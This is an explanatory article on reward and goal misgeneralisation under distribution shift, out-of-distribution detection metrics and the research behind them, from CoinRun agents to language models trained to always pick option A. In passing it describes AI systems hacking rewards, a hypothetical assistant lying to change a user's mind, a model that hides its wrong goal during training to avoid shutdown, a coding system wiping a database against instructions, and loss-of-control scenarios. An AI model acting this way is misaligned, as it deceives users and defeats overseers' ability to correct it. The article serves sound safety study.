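# Reward misgeneralisation under distribution shift, and detecting out-of-distribution inputs as a safeguard

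## What do reward misgeneralisation and out-of-distribution detection mean?

Reward misgeneralisation occurs when an AI system learns an objective that matches the intended one on its training data but differs from it in new situations. This can happen in an agent, which takes actions, or in a reward model, a network that scores other systems' outputs during their training. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods try to automatically identify inputs unlike those a system learned from. They can help guard against reward misgeneralisation because it stays hidden until the situation changes. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut, proposes that AI systems should recognise unfamiliar situations and then act cautiously, for example by asking a person for help.

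### Training, reward and policy

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Training adjusts these settings in small steps to improve the outputs by some measure. In reinforcement learning, that measure is a reward, a number that rises when the system does something desirable and falls when it does something undesirable. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training pushes the policy towards actions that earned more reward. A programmer can write the reward for a video game as a line of code, but nobody can do this for "a helpful answer", so chatbot developers use a substitute. People compare two answers and mark the better one, and the developers train a reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. Those scores then serve as the reward while the chatbot trains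 further. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Distribution shift

Training examples come from a distribution, which is a range of situations that each occur with some frequency. Inputs from the same distribution are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use. Plaut gives two real examples. Neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from one hospital did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. A self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify a person crossing the street outside a crosswalk. Plaut considers such shifts inevitable in real-world use because the world keeps changing after training ends.

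*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two general types of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the inputs look different, so their distribution P(X) changes, but the correct answers stay the same. In semantic shift, the distribution of correct answers, P(Y), changes, usually because a new kind of thing appears, and the inputs change too.

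*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example, and the same robot can illustrate the difference between covariate shift and semantic shift. Suppose the robot was trained in one office building and then moved to another with darker carpets and dimmer lights. A paper cup looks different to the robot's camera but still belongs in the bin, so this is covariate shift. If someone then brings a dog to work, that is semantic shift, because the training building had no animals and nothing the robot learned to do is right for a dog. Amodei and colleagues imagine the robot trying to wash an office pet with soap.

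According to Yang and colleagues, work on OOD detection concentrates on semantic shift, where the system should decline to answer. Researchers more often use covariate shift to test whether a system still performs well, since a robot that stopped at every dark carpet would be of little use. Some of the failures below involve only familiar objects in unfamiliar places.

### Four failures of a cleaning robot

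Suppose the developers reward the robot whenever its camera sees no mess. Amodei and colleagues suggest that such a robot might learn to cover the mess or disable its own camera. This is reward misspecification. The reward was already wrong on the training data, so the robot would misbehave even in the first building. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this goal misspecification.

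The developers fix the reward by having a person check each room. The robot now gains a point for every piece of rubbish in the bin and loses several for every personal belonging it throws away. It learns to clean the training building well. In a new building with glass partitions, its camera measures distances incorrectly, and the robot drives into a pane and stays there. This is a capability failure because the robot no longer acts competently. It does little damage apart from leaving the floor uncleaned.

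A robot trained with the same corrected reward can still fail in another way. In the training building, everything on the floor happened to be rubbish and everything on the desks belonged to someone, so the goals "throw away rubbish" and "throw away whatever lies on the floor" earned exactly the same reward. In the new building, a phone has slipped off a desk. The robot has seen both phones and floors before. If it learned the floor-clearing goal, it steers neatly around the chairs, picks up the phone and drops it in the bin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which the robot keeps its skills in the new building but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. "Throw away whatever lies on the floor" is a proxy goal, one that coincides with the intended goal in training but not everywhere.

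Checking every room by hand is expensive, so the developers train a reward model instead. Staff compare pairs of photographs of cleaned rooms and correctly mark the tidier one every time. The tidier room usually has fewer objects in view, and the reward model learns to give emptier rooms higher scores. A new robot, still in training, then pushes all the chairs into the corridor. None of the photographs showed a room like that, but the reward model gives it a very high score, and training reinforces the behaviour. This is reward-model misgeneralisation. As in reward misspecification, the robot is doing what it was rewarded for, and the reward is wrong. Here, though, the reward is wrong because the reward model generalised badly to a room unlike any in its training data, even though the judgements it learned from were correct.

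Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both capability failure and goal misgeneralisation in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order in a simulated 3D world, and it learned to do so by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a capability failure. When they swapped the partner for one that took a wrong order, the goal misgeneralised: the agent skilfully followed the new partner past every obstacle and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. It did worse than an agent that stood still or moved at random, which would usually have earned a reward of zero or one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue more generally that an agent that has lost its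 competence can cause accidents, while one that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

The word "goal" describes behaviour in these definitions. Shah and colleagues do not require a network to represent a goal, let alone have a desire. For them, goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system could do the intended task in the new situation, but its behaviour there fits some other task. Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent earns little reward because it acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. The definitions differ on a robot whose camera is too coarse to tell a phone from a sweet wrapper. Shah and colleagues would class its mistake as a failure of capability, while Langosco and colleagues' definition could count it as goal misgeneralisation.

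Usage varies a good deal beyond this. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies "reward misgeneralization" only to reward models, meaning those that rely on features irrelevant to human preference, such as the length of an answer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already used the term in this narrower sense. It classes the problem as fundamental because it can arise even when every training label is correct. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) attributes the problem to the fact that people judge only a very small part of all possible questions and answers, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest.

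Reward hacking is when a policy scores highly without doing what its designers wanted. The term describes the policy's behaviour, whereas reward misspecification and reward-model misgeneralisation are reasons why that behaviour is possible. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking, but this blurs a practical distinction. The robot that binned the phone had exploited no flaw in its reward, so better scoring of the same training rooms would not have changed what it learned.

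### How to measure a detector

An OOD detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The score can be computed in many ways, for instance from a network's uncertainty about its own answer. Related fields include anomaly detection, novelty detection, open set recognition and outlier detection. Yang and colleagues say the differences between them often confuse readers.

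Where to put the threshold is a matter of trade-offs. A low one catches more unfamiliar inputs and also raises more false alarms. Suppose the cleaning robot takes 1,000 pictures in a day, of which 100 are truly OOD, and its detector produces these invented counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD pictures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| In-distribution pictures | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of cases deserving an alarm that get one, here 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, here 45 / (45 + 855), or 5%. Neither figure reflects how rare the unfamiliar pictures are. If only 100 pictures in 10,000 were OOD, the same detector would raise 80 justified alarms and 495 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven would be justified.

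Each threshold gives a different recall and false positive rate, which makes detectors hard to compare. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from one extreme to the other. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, as *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) explains. For example, if three OOD pictures score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three ordinary ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the OOD picture scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

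Hendrycks and Gimpel took a network trained on newspaper text to label parts of speech, and measured how well a simple score could pick out words from other sources. The AUROC was 0.80 for words from tweets, but only 0.61 for words from blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

A detector with a high AUROC may still be unusable, because AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel add a second measure for that reason. Papers also differ in which inputs they count as positive. Yang and colleagues describe evaluations that count familiar inputs as positive, so a "false positive" is an unfamiliar input mistaken for a familiar one. Switching conventions changes the false positive rate but not the AUROC.

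Designers also have to decide what should trigger an alarm. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong answers as two related problems. Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers don't always occur together, because the robot may clean a strange room perfectly and break a cup in a familiar one.

### Loss of control

The most serious outcome that researchers link to wrongly learned goals is loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define it as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They focus on active loss of control, where a system undermines human oversight, rather than passive loss of control, where people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups both under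 one heading.

Other definitions set a lower bar. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared several and found no consensus. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that this wording could cover a coding system that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions. The stricter definition does not cover that case, because people easily regained control. Under both definitions, people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions, which is the important element for reward misgeneralisation.

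A wrongly learned goal does not cause active loss of control by itself. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. Goal misgeneralisation affects the propensity. They list it, along with misspecification, as one way a system can acquire goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. The robot that throws away phones has such a goal, but people still control it because anyone in the office can switch it off.

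### Origins of the terms

The two lines of research have partly separate histories. In June 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed robustness to distributional shift among five practical research problems in AI safety. They wanted a system in new surroundings to often perform well and to know when it was performing badly, and they said that how agents should respond to unfamiliar inputs was mostly unexplored. That October Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a baseline for detection that uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability a classifier gives to its top answer. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". In 2021 Langosco and colleagues used the term "objective robustness failure" for a system pursuing the wrong goal in new surroundings, and in the 2022 version of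 their paper they adopted "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues. Their best-known example is a video-game agent that learned to fetch a coin from the right-hand end of each level and still ran to the right when the coin was somewhere else.

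## How can an agent trained on the right reward learn the wrong goal?

Training scores an agent only on what it does in the training situations. If two goals lead to the same behaviour there, they earn the same reward and the training data don't distinguish between them, a problem called underdetermination. Plaut illustrates it with a robot that learns to make coffee on a counter holding only mugs and ingredients, then works in a real kitchen where a vase stands in the way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three are compatible with the robot's training. More practice on the same counter would not help. Adding vases to the training counter would settle what to do about vases, but not about other objects that nobody thought to include.

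Shah and colleagues work through an example small enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights from the past choices of a customer, Alice. It scores each flight by adding up three weighted features: the cost, the number of stops, and whether any of the flying happens at night. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three and stops most of all. The assistant searches for weights that reproduce her choices and happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2, which favour expensive night flights. These are the scores for the two choices in the training data:

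| Choice | Flight | Alice's weights | Assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Cost 7, direct, night (Alice took this) | −10 | 9 |
| First | Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| First | Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Second | Cost 8, direct, night (Alice took this) | −11 | 10 |
| Second | Cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Second | Cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights rank Alice's flight first each time because both penalise stops heavily and only one flight was direct. If Alice later has several direct flights available, her weights favour a cheap daytime flight, while the assistant's favour an expensive night flight. In Shah and colleagues' test case, the assistant books the flight she would like least.

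Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem as a mathematical result. They call a training environment ambiguous between the training objective U and another objective Ũ if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under all the conditions available for training. Suppose that under some other conditions, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U. Then a training method that may produce any agent that is optimal in training may produce one that pursues Ũ in new situations. The result shows that a correct reward does not guarantee the right goal. It does not give the probability of learning the wrong one, because it assumes that the method has no bias towards any of these agents, and real training methods favour some goals over others.

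### The CoinRun experiments

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents learning the wrong goal from the right reward. They used video games from a benchmark called Procgen, in which a program generates a different layout for every level so that an agent cannot memorise a sequence of moves. In one of these games, CoinRun, the agent sees the screen, starts at the left and has to jump over obstacles and avoid enemies. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10 and everything else earns 0, as the designers intended. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. It then collected the coin roughly 95% of the time, according to Plaut.

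The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent ran and dodged enemies as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Agents trained with different random seeds behaved the same way. If an agent died or got stuck, the researchers counted that separately as a failure of capability.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes hit it by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Their trained agent missed it less often, so the coin may have had some influence. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that the agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it was mostly hitting the coin by accident. In both studies, varying the coin's position during training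 greatly reduced the problem.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. They trained a mouse agent to reach cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. In another version, they trained it to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then tested it in a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. The mouse went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to it. This is an error only if the designers wanted lines rather than yellow things, and nothing in the training mazes distinguished the two.

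In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for every chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped the agent earn more reward. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen.

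### Different proxy goals inside one agent

The agent in CoinRun may have learned to move right, but a goal of seeking the wall at the end of the level could also explain its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues could test this because their agent has two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses the moves. The critic estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its current position, and these estimates guide the actor during training.

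They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Next they made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stayed there or come back. But in all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. The critic had learned to value the wall rather than the coin, and the actor had simply learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one. Plaut says the CoinRun agent learned to go to the right-hand wall, which fits the critic better than the actor.

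Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internals of one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In its training mazes, the cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five area at the top right. They tested the agent on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged at some square. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using just three distances, such as the distance from that square to the cheese, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

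Mini and colleagues also found eleven groups of internal values that tracked where the cheese was. Copying these values from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the agent's preferred move at the parting square in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. They conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. This agent had learned to seek the cheese as well as the corner, so it is a simplification to say that it learned a single goal.

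### Telling agents from devices

Langosco and colleagues formally define the intended objective as the training reward R, and the behavioural objective as the reward R′ that the agent appears to optimise in the new environment. To decide whether a system is optimising anything, they use a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when they describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent when they describe it by the goal it optimises. Physics predicts a falling stone's path more easily than a goal does, since wanting to reach the ground would not explain why the stone follows a parabola. For the network in the Go-playing program AlphaGo, "it wants to win" is a short and useful description, while the mechanical description is a huge list of numbers.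 A thermostat is a borderline case.

The definition applies this distinction to a trajectory τ, the record of what the system did in the new environment:

1. List the possible goals and give each goal R a prior probability η_agt(R). List the possible devices and give each device d a prior probability η_dev(d).
2. Calculate how probable τ would be for a system pursuing each goal, p_agt(τ | R), and for each device, p_dev(τ | d).
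3. Average over each list, weighting by the priors: p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d).
4. The policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories.
5. To infer which goal it is pursuing, update the prior: η_agt(R | τ) is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

In an invented example, a mouse starts at the bottom left of a large open grid, with cheese further along the bottom edge. It takes six steps, some up and some right, and misses the cheese. Suppose the only possible goals are the four corners, each with a prior of 1/4. A mouse heading for the top-right corner can go up or right at every step, so it would take this exact path with probability (1/2)⁶, or 1/64. No perfect route to another corner includes both up and right steps, so p_agt(τ) is 1/4 × 1/64,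 or 1/256. If the only possible device is a mouse that picks one of four directions at random, p_dev(τ) is (1/4)⁶, or 1/4,096. The path is 16 times more probable under the agent model than under the device model, so the definition classes the failure as goal misgeneralisation.

If we add a second device that goes up or right at random, and give each device a prior of 1/2, p_dev(τ) rises to about 1/126. That is twice p_agt(τ), so the same path no longer counts as goal-directed. Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence and describe the probability that a system is an agent as subjective, because it depends on what the observer already knows and can compute.

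Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on paths in a simple 20-by-20 grid. The probability of coming from an agent was 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random unless it happened to meet a memorised route. The researchers had scripted these paths, so the check shows that the formula can separate clear cases, not that it works on trained networks. In the video games, they used judgement to identify a plausible proxy goal. They acknowledge that it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals, that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments, and that the definition does not fit systems of several agents. The definition also sets no threshold for "little" reward.

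### A definition based on capabilities

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation without using priors. In their definition, a model is capable of a task in some setting if it needs only quick tuning, such as a new prompt or a little extra training, to do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well with no tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal. This definition covers any learning system, including the flight assistant, whereas Langosco and colleagues' definition covers only reinforcement learning. However, it does not specify exactly what counts as quick tuning or doing a task well, and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

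Friedl and colleagues give a more exact definition. The agent must be optimal for the intended objective under all training conditions. Under the new conditions, it must be optimal for some other objective and very far from optimal for the intended one. Few real agents would meet this definition, since even the CoinRun agent missed about one coin in twenty during training.

The agent that followed a misleading partner around the coloured spheres is one of Shah and colleagues' main examples. Its reward depended only on the spheres it visited, not on staying near the partner. In training, the partner sometimes disappeared partway through, and the agent learned to remember the order of the spheres and carry on alone. The intended behaviour with a misleading partner was to follow at first, notice the penalty and then explore. Shah and colleagues found the failure in a system built for research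 on how agents learn from others.

In another example, the agent's own success changes its situation. The agent moves around a grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy any monster that runs into it. Shah and colleagues trained the agent on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present and collecting shields was sensible. They then tested it in 200-step games. After the first 25 steps or so, it had often destroyed all the monsters, yet it kept favouring shields over apples. An agent trained on 200-step games switched to apples. The agent trained on short games had earned points for apples and never for shields, so it had enough information to distinguish the goal of collecting apples from that of collecting shields. But favouring shields worked well enough in short games that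 training did not correct it.

A language model can fail in the same way without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of the two unknowns in an expression and then evaluates it. The model correctly handled new expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it first asked, "What's 6?" In every example, the computer had asked at least one question before answering.

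### Does "goal" read too much into behaviour?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is directed at a goal. They mainly criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that the goal predicts its choices. They imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a random walk looks the same as a perfect search. If a mouse does run to a piece of cheese, its goal could be that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Adding conditions to these goals produces still more goals that fit the mouse's behaviour.

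The usual reply is that the definitions describe only behaviour. Shah and colleagues accept that several goals can fit the same behaviour and say that it does not reveal a single one. Researchers can diagnose the CoinRun failure by seeing that the agent acts competently but its behaviour does not fit the goal "get the coin", without deciding whether its goal is "move right" or "reach the wall". Plaut adds that an agent's true internal goal cannot be observed directly and may not be a coherent concept, and that wrong goals matter only because they predict bad behaviour. Plaut still finds it useful to talk about goals, because an agent that tries to be safe and fails is different from one that does not try.

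This answers the objection for diagnosis, but prediction is harder. "Move right" and "reach the wall" fit the CoinRun agent's behaviour equally well until someone makes the wall permeable. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that such limits are general. In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned perfectly how each affects its training population. Doctors then want to use it on patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the AI has done so far, yet they would lead it to choose opposite treatments for these patients.

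The AI may also have learned a proxy for the health measure it was meant to improve. Bellot and colleagues show that if observers know nothing about how the two relate, they can infer nothing about the AI's choices in the new situation. If observers know that the proxy agrees at least 90% of the time when the measure indicates health, they can put limits on how strongly the AI might prefer one treatment, but in this example the limits are too wide to rule out either treatment. Observers can therefore use a behavioural definition to identify goal misgeneralisation after it has happened, yet still be unable to predict what the agent will do next.

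### Why competence makes the failure worse

The agent with the misleading partner did worse than one that stood still because it was skilled enough to keep reaching penalties. Competence at pursuing a wrong goal is dangerous only when that goal leads to bad outcomes. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin only misses the reward, and Plaut calls its wrong goal neutral.

Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI assistant that arranges Alice's social life. Before the COVID-19 pandemic she always met friends in restaurants, so the assistant learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange what she prefers. During the pandemic she asks for a video call. The assistant knows what she wants but tries to change her mind by telling her falsely that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. A less capable assistant with the same goal might have booked an unwanted table, which Alice could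 have cancelled.

They also imagine a model that has the wrong goal and knows that its developers will shut it down if it behaves badly. During training it acts exactly like a model with the intended goal, so even a perfect reward would score the two the same. This is only a thought experiment in their paper, and they add that many of their real examples were designed to misgeneralise and so are little evidence of how often the problem arises in practice. Competence also matters here, because a model too weak to foresee the shutdown would be more likely to reveal its goal during training, while the developers could still correct it.

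## What decides which goal is learned, in games and in language models?

Slightly varying the coin's position during training can be enough to correct the CoinRun agent's goal. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each training level, the agent learned to fetch coins anywhere, including places where it had never seen one. Likewise, when the agent that collected too many shields was trained on 100-step games instead of 25-step games, it behaved almost exactly like an agent trained on 200-step games.

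Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point out that Langosco's team had prevented the CoinRun error by moving the coin in just 2% of training levels, but had not tried smaller shares. Abdel Sadek's team tested a range of shares in three maze games of their own. In the first game, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish. The third is a version of Keys and Chests in which most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent pursuing the proxy goal there can miss some of the intended reward, such as when the cheese is away from the corner.

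In the corner game and in Keys and Chests, agents with ordinary training generally pursued the proxy goal until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

### Minimax regret

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises expected value, the average reward over the training levels. Rare levels barely affect this average, so an agent can fail in all of them and still score well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret instead. An agent's regret in a level is the difference between the most reward that any policy could expect there and what the agent's own policy can expect:

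regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the level and V is the expected reward. In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to minimise that maximum.

Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and that the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels. Two possible policies compare as follows:

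| Policy | Reward, cheese in corner | Reward, cheese elsewhere | Average in training | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

Real training rarely finds the best policy. If it stops at any policy whose average reward is within 0.02 of the best, it could produce either mouse. If it instead stops at any policy whose worst-case regret is at most 0.02, it could not produce the corner-seeking mouse, because the adversary would always put the cheese away from the corner. Any mouse it produced would have to earn at least 0.98 wherever the cheese was.

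Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of each half of this example. Let ε be the tolerance, α and β the shares of distinguishing levels during and after training, and C an amount of reward that an agent pursuing the proxy goal can lose in each of those levels. The first theorem concerns expected value, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no greater than ε, some policy passes training even though it perfectly pursues the proxy goal afterwards and falls more than βC short of the best possible reward. The theorem does not show that this error is likely. According to the second theorem, any policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the lowest achievable is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of the levels.

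Choosing levels by regret works better here than choosing levels where the agent earns little reward. An adversary that minimises reward could keep choosing a maze where walls block off the cheese, and the mouse would learn nothing from it. The regret in that maze is zero because no policy could do better.

The second theorem covers only levels that the adversary can choose, and it assumes that the reward is correct in all of them. It also assumes that someone can work out the regret, which means knowing the best possible reward in each level. In their experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues either calculated the best possible reward exactly or used the highest reward the agent had earned in that level. One type of adversary stored the high-regret levels it found and replayed them. A more advanced type also edited the stored levels to make new ones.

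In the corner game, every regret-based method taught the mouse to seek the cheese when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10%. The editing adversary with exact regret remained robust in all three games at every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001%. The other combinations failed when distinguishing levels became too rare. With no distinguishing levels, even the editing adversary could help only if its edits could create some.

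The method did worst in Keys and Chests, where the editing adversary with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. In levels with only three chests, the agent rarely earned a high reward by chance, so the estimate of the best possible reward was probably too low. The adversary then missed the levels that the agent needed to practise.

### The order of training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents trained on one task after another, as most modern AI systems are. Each agent moved through 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Brown and Young trained twelve agents on a single object, then trained copies of each on a second object, which gave 96 more. They tested all 108 agents in 276 maze environments, each containing a different pair of objects from a set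 of 24, with 100 attempts in each environment. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. Black mattered least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Agents also continued to value features of their first object after training on a second object that lacked them.

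Brown and Young built a simple model to predict these preferences using only an agent's training history. In this model, an object's value v is the sum of the values of its features. An agent alone with the object goes to it with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Training on an object raises the values of its features until v reaches a fixed target.

For example, suppose the target is 2 and all features start at 0 and change equally fast. Training on a red cross makes red and cross worth 1 each. If the agent then trains on a red diamond, the diamond is already worth 1 because it is red. Only 1 is missing, so red and diamond each gain 0.5. Crosses are now worth 1 and diamonds 0.5, so the agent will prefer a blue cross to a blue diamond even though its most recent rewards came from diamonds. If the training order were reversed, it would prefer the blue diamond.

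In the full model, some features can change faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted its 57 parameters to 298 agents, including some that had trained with distracting objects in the maze. The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, again excluding near ties. A version based only on the last stage of training was correct in 77.28%. When they ignored attempts in which the agent reached neither object, the figures were 79.03% and 71.69%.

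These percentages come from the same agents that Brown and Young used to fit the model, but its average error was only slightly higher on held-out agents. A version given both training objects but not their order was right 87.10% of the time. Order can therefore change an individual agent's preferences, but it explained little of the overall variation. The study used one kind of network, one training algorithm and at most two stages, so it does not show that the same model would work for a chatbot.

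### Do language models misgeneralise goals?

In February 2026, Plaut knew of no systematic study of goal misgeneralisation in language models. One difficulty is determining what is out-of-distribution for these models. Developers first train them on enormous collections of text, which they usually do not publish, and a situation missing from later training may have been common in that text.

It can also be hard to tell what the training rewarded. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions, where being informative was right. But the people who judged its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the reward itself was wrong. Shah and colleagues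 don't settle which explanation is correct.

Later studies avoid both difficulties by deliberately building the ambiguity into the training. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created a close equivalent of CoinRun. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train ten language models on them. In one version of the training data, the correct answer was always option A. Every rewarded answer was correct, but always choosing A earned the same reward as solving the problems. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled.

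Many of the models learned to choose A. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family chose it 99% of the time and got about 26% of the answers right, roughly the same as guessing. After training on shuffled options, it got about 67% right. The larger Qwen2.5 models still solved the problems, but size alone did not determine the outcome, since Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose A 94% of the time.

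Some models worked out the right answer and then chose A anyway. Another language model, acting as judge, found that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did this on 66% of the test problems, compared with 6% after training on shuffled options. An automatic check for the correct number in the model's reasoning gave rates of 19% and zero, respectively. The estimates differ, but both show that the model could still do much of the mathematics.

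The habit also spread to other subjects. The 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A on 77% of 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, up from 27%. When Mishra and colleagues had it choose between honest work and something harmful, it chose the harmful option 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. They tested only one prompt, so this is weak evidence about the model's values in general. More training with shuffled options removed the habit in some models, but in two of three runs the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A on about 84% of the questions in other subjects.

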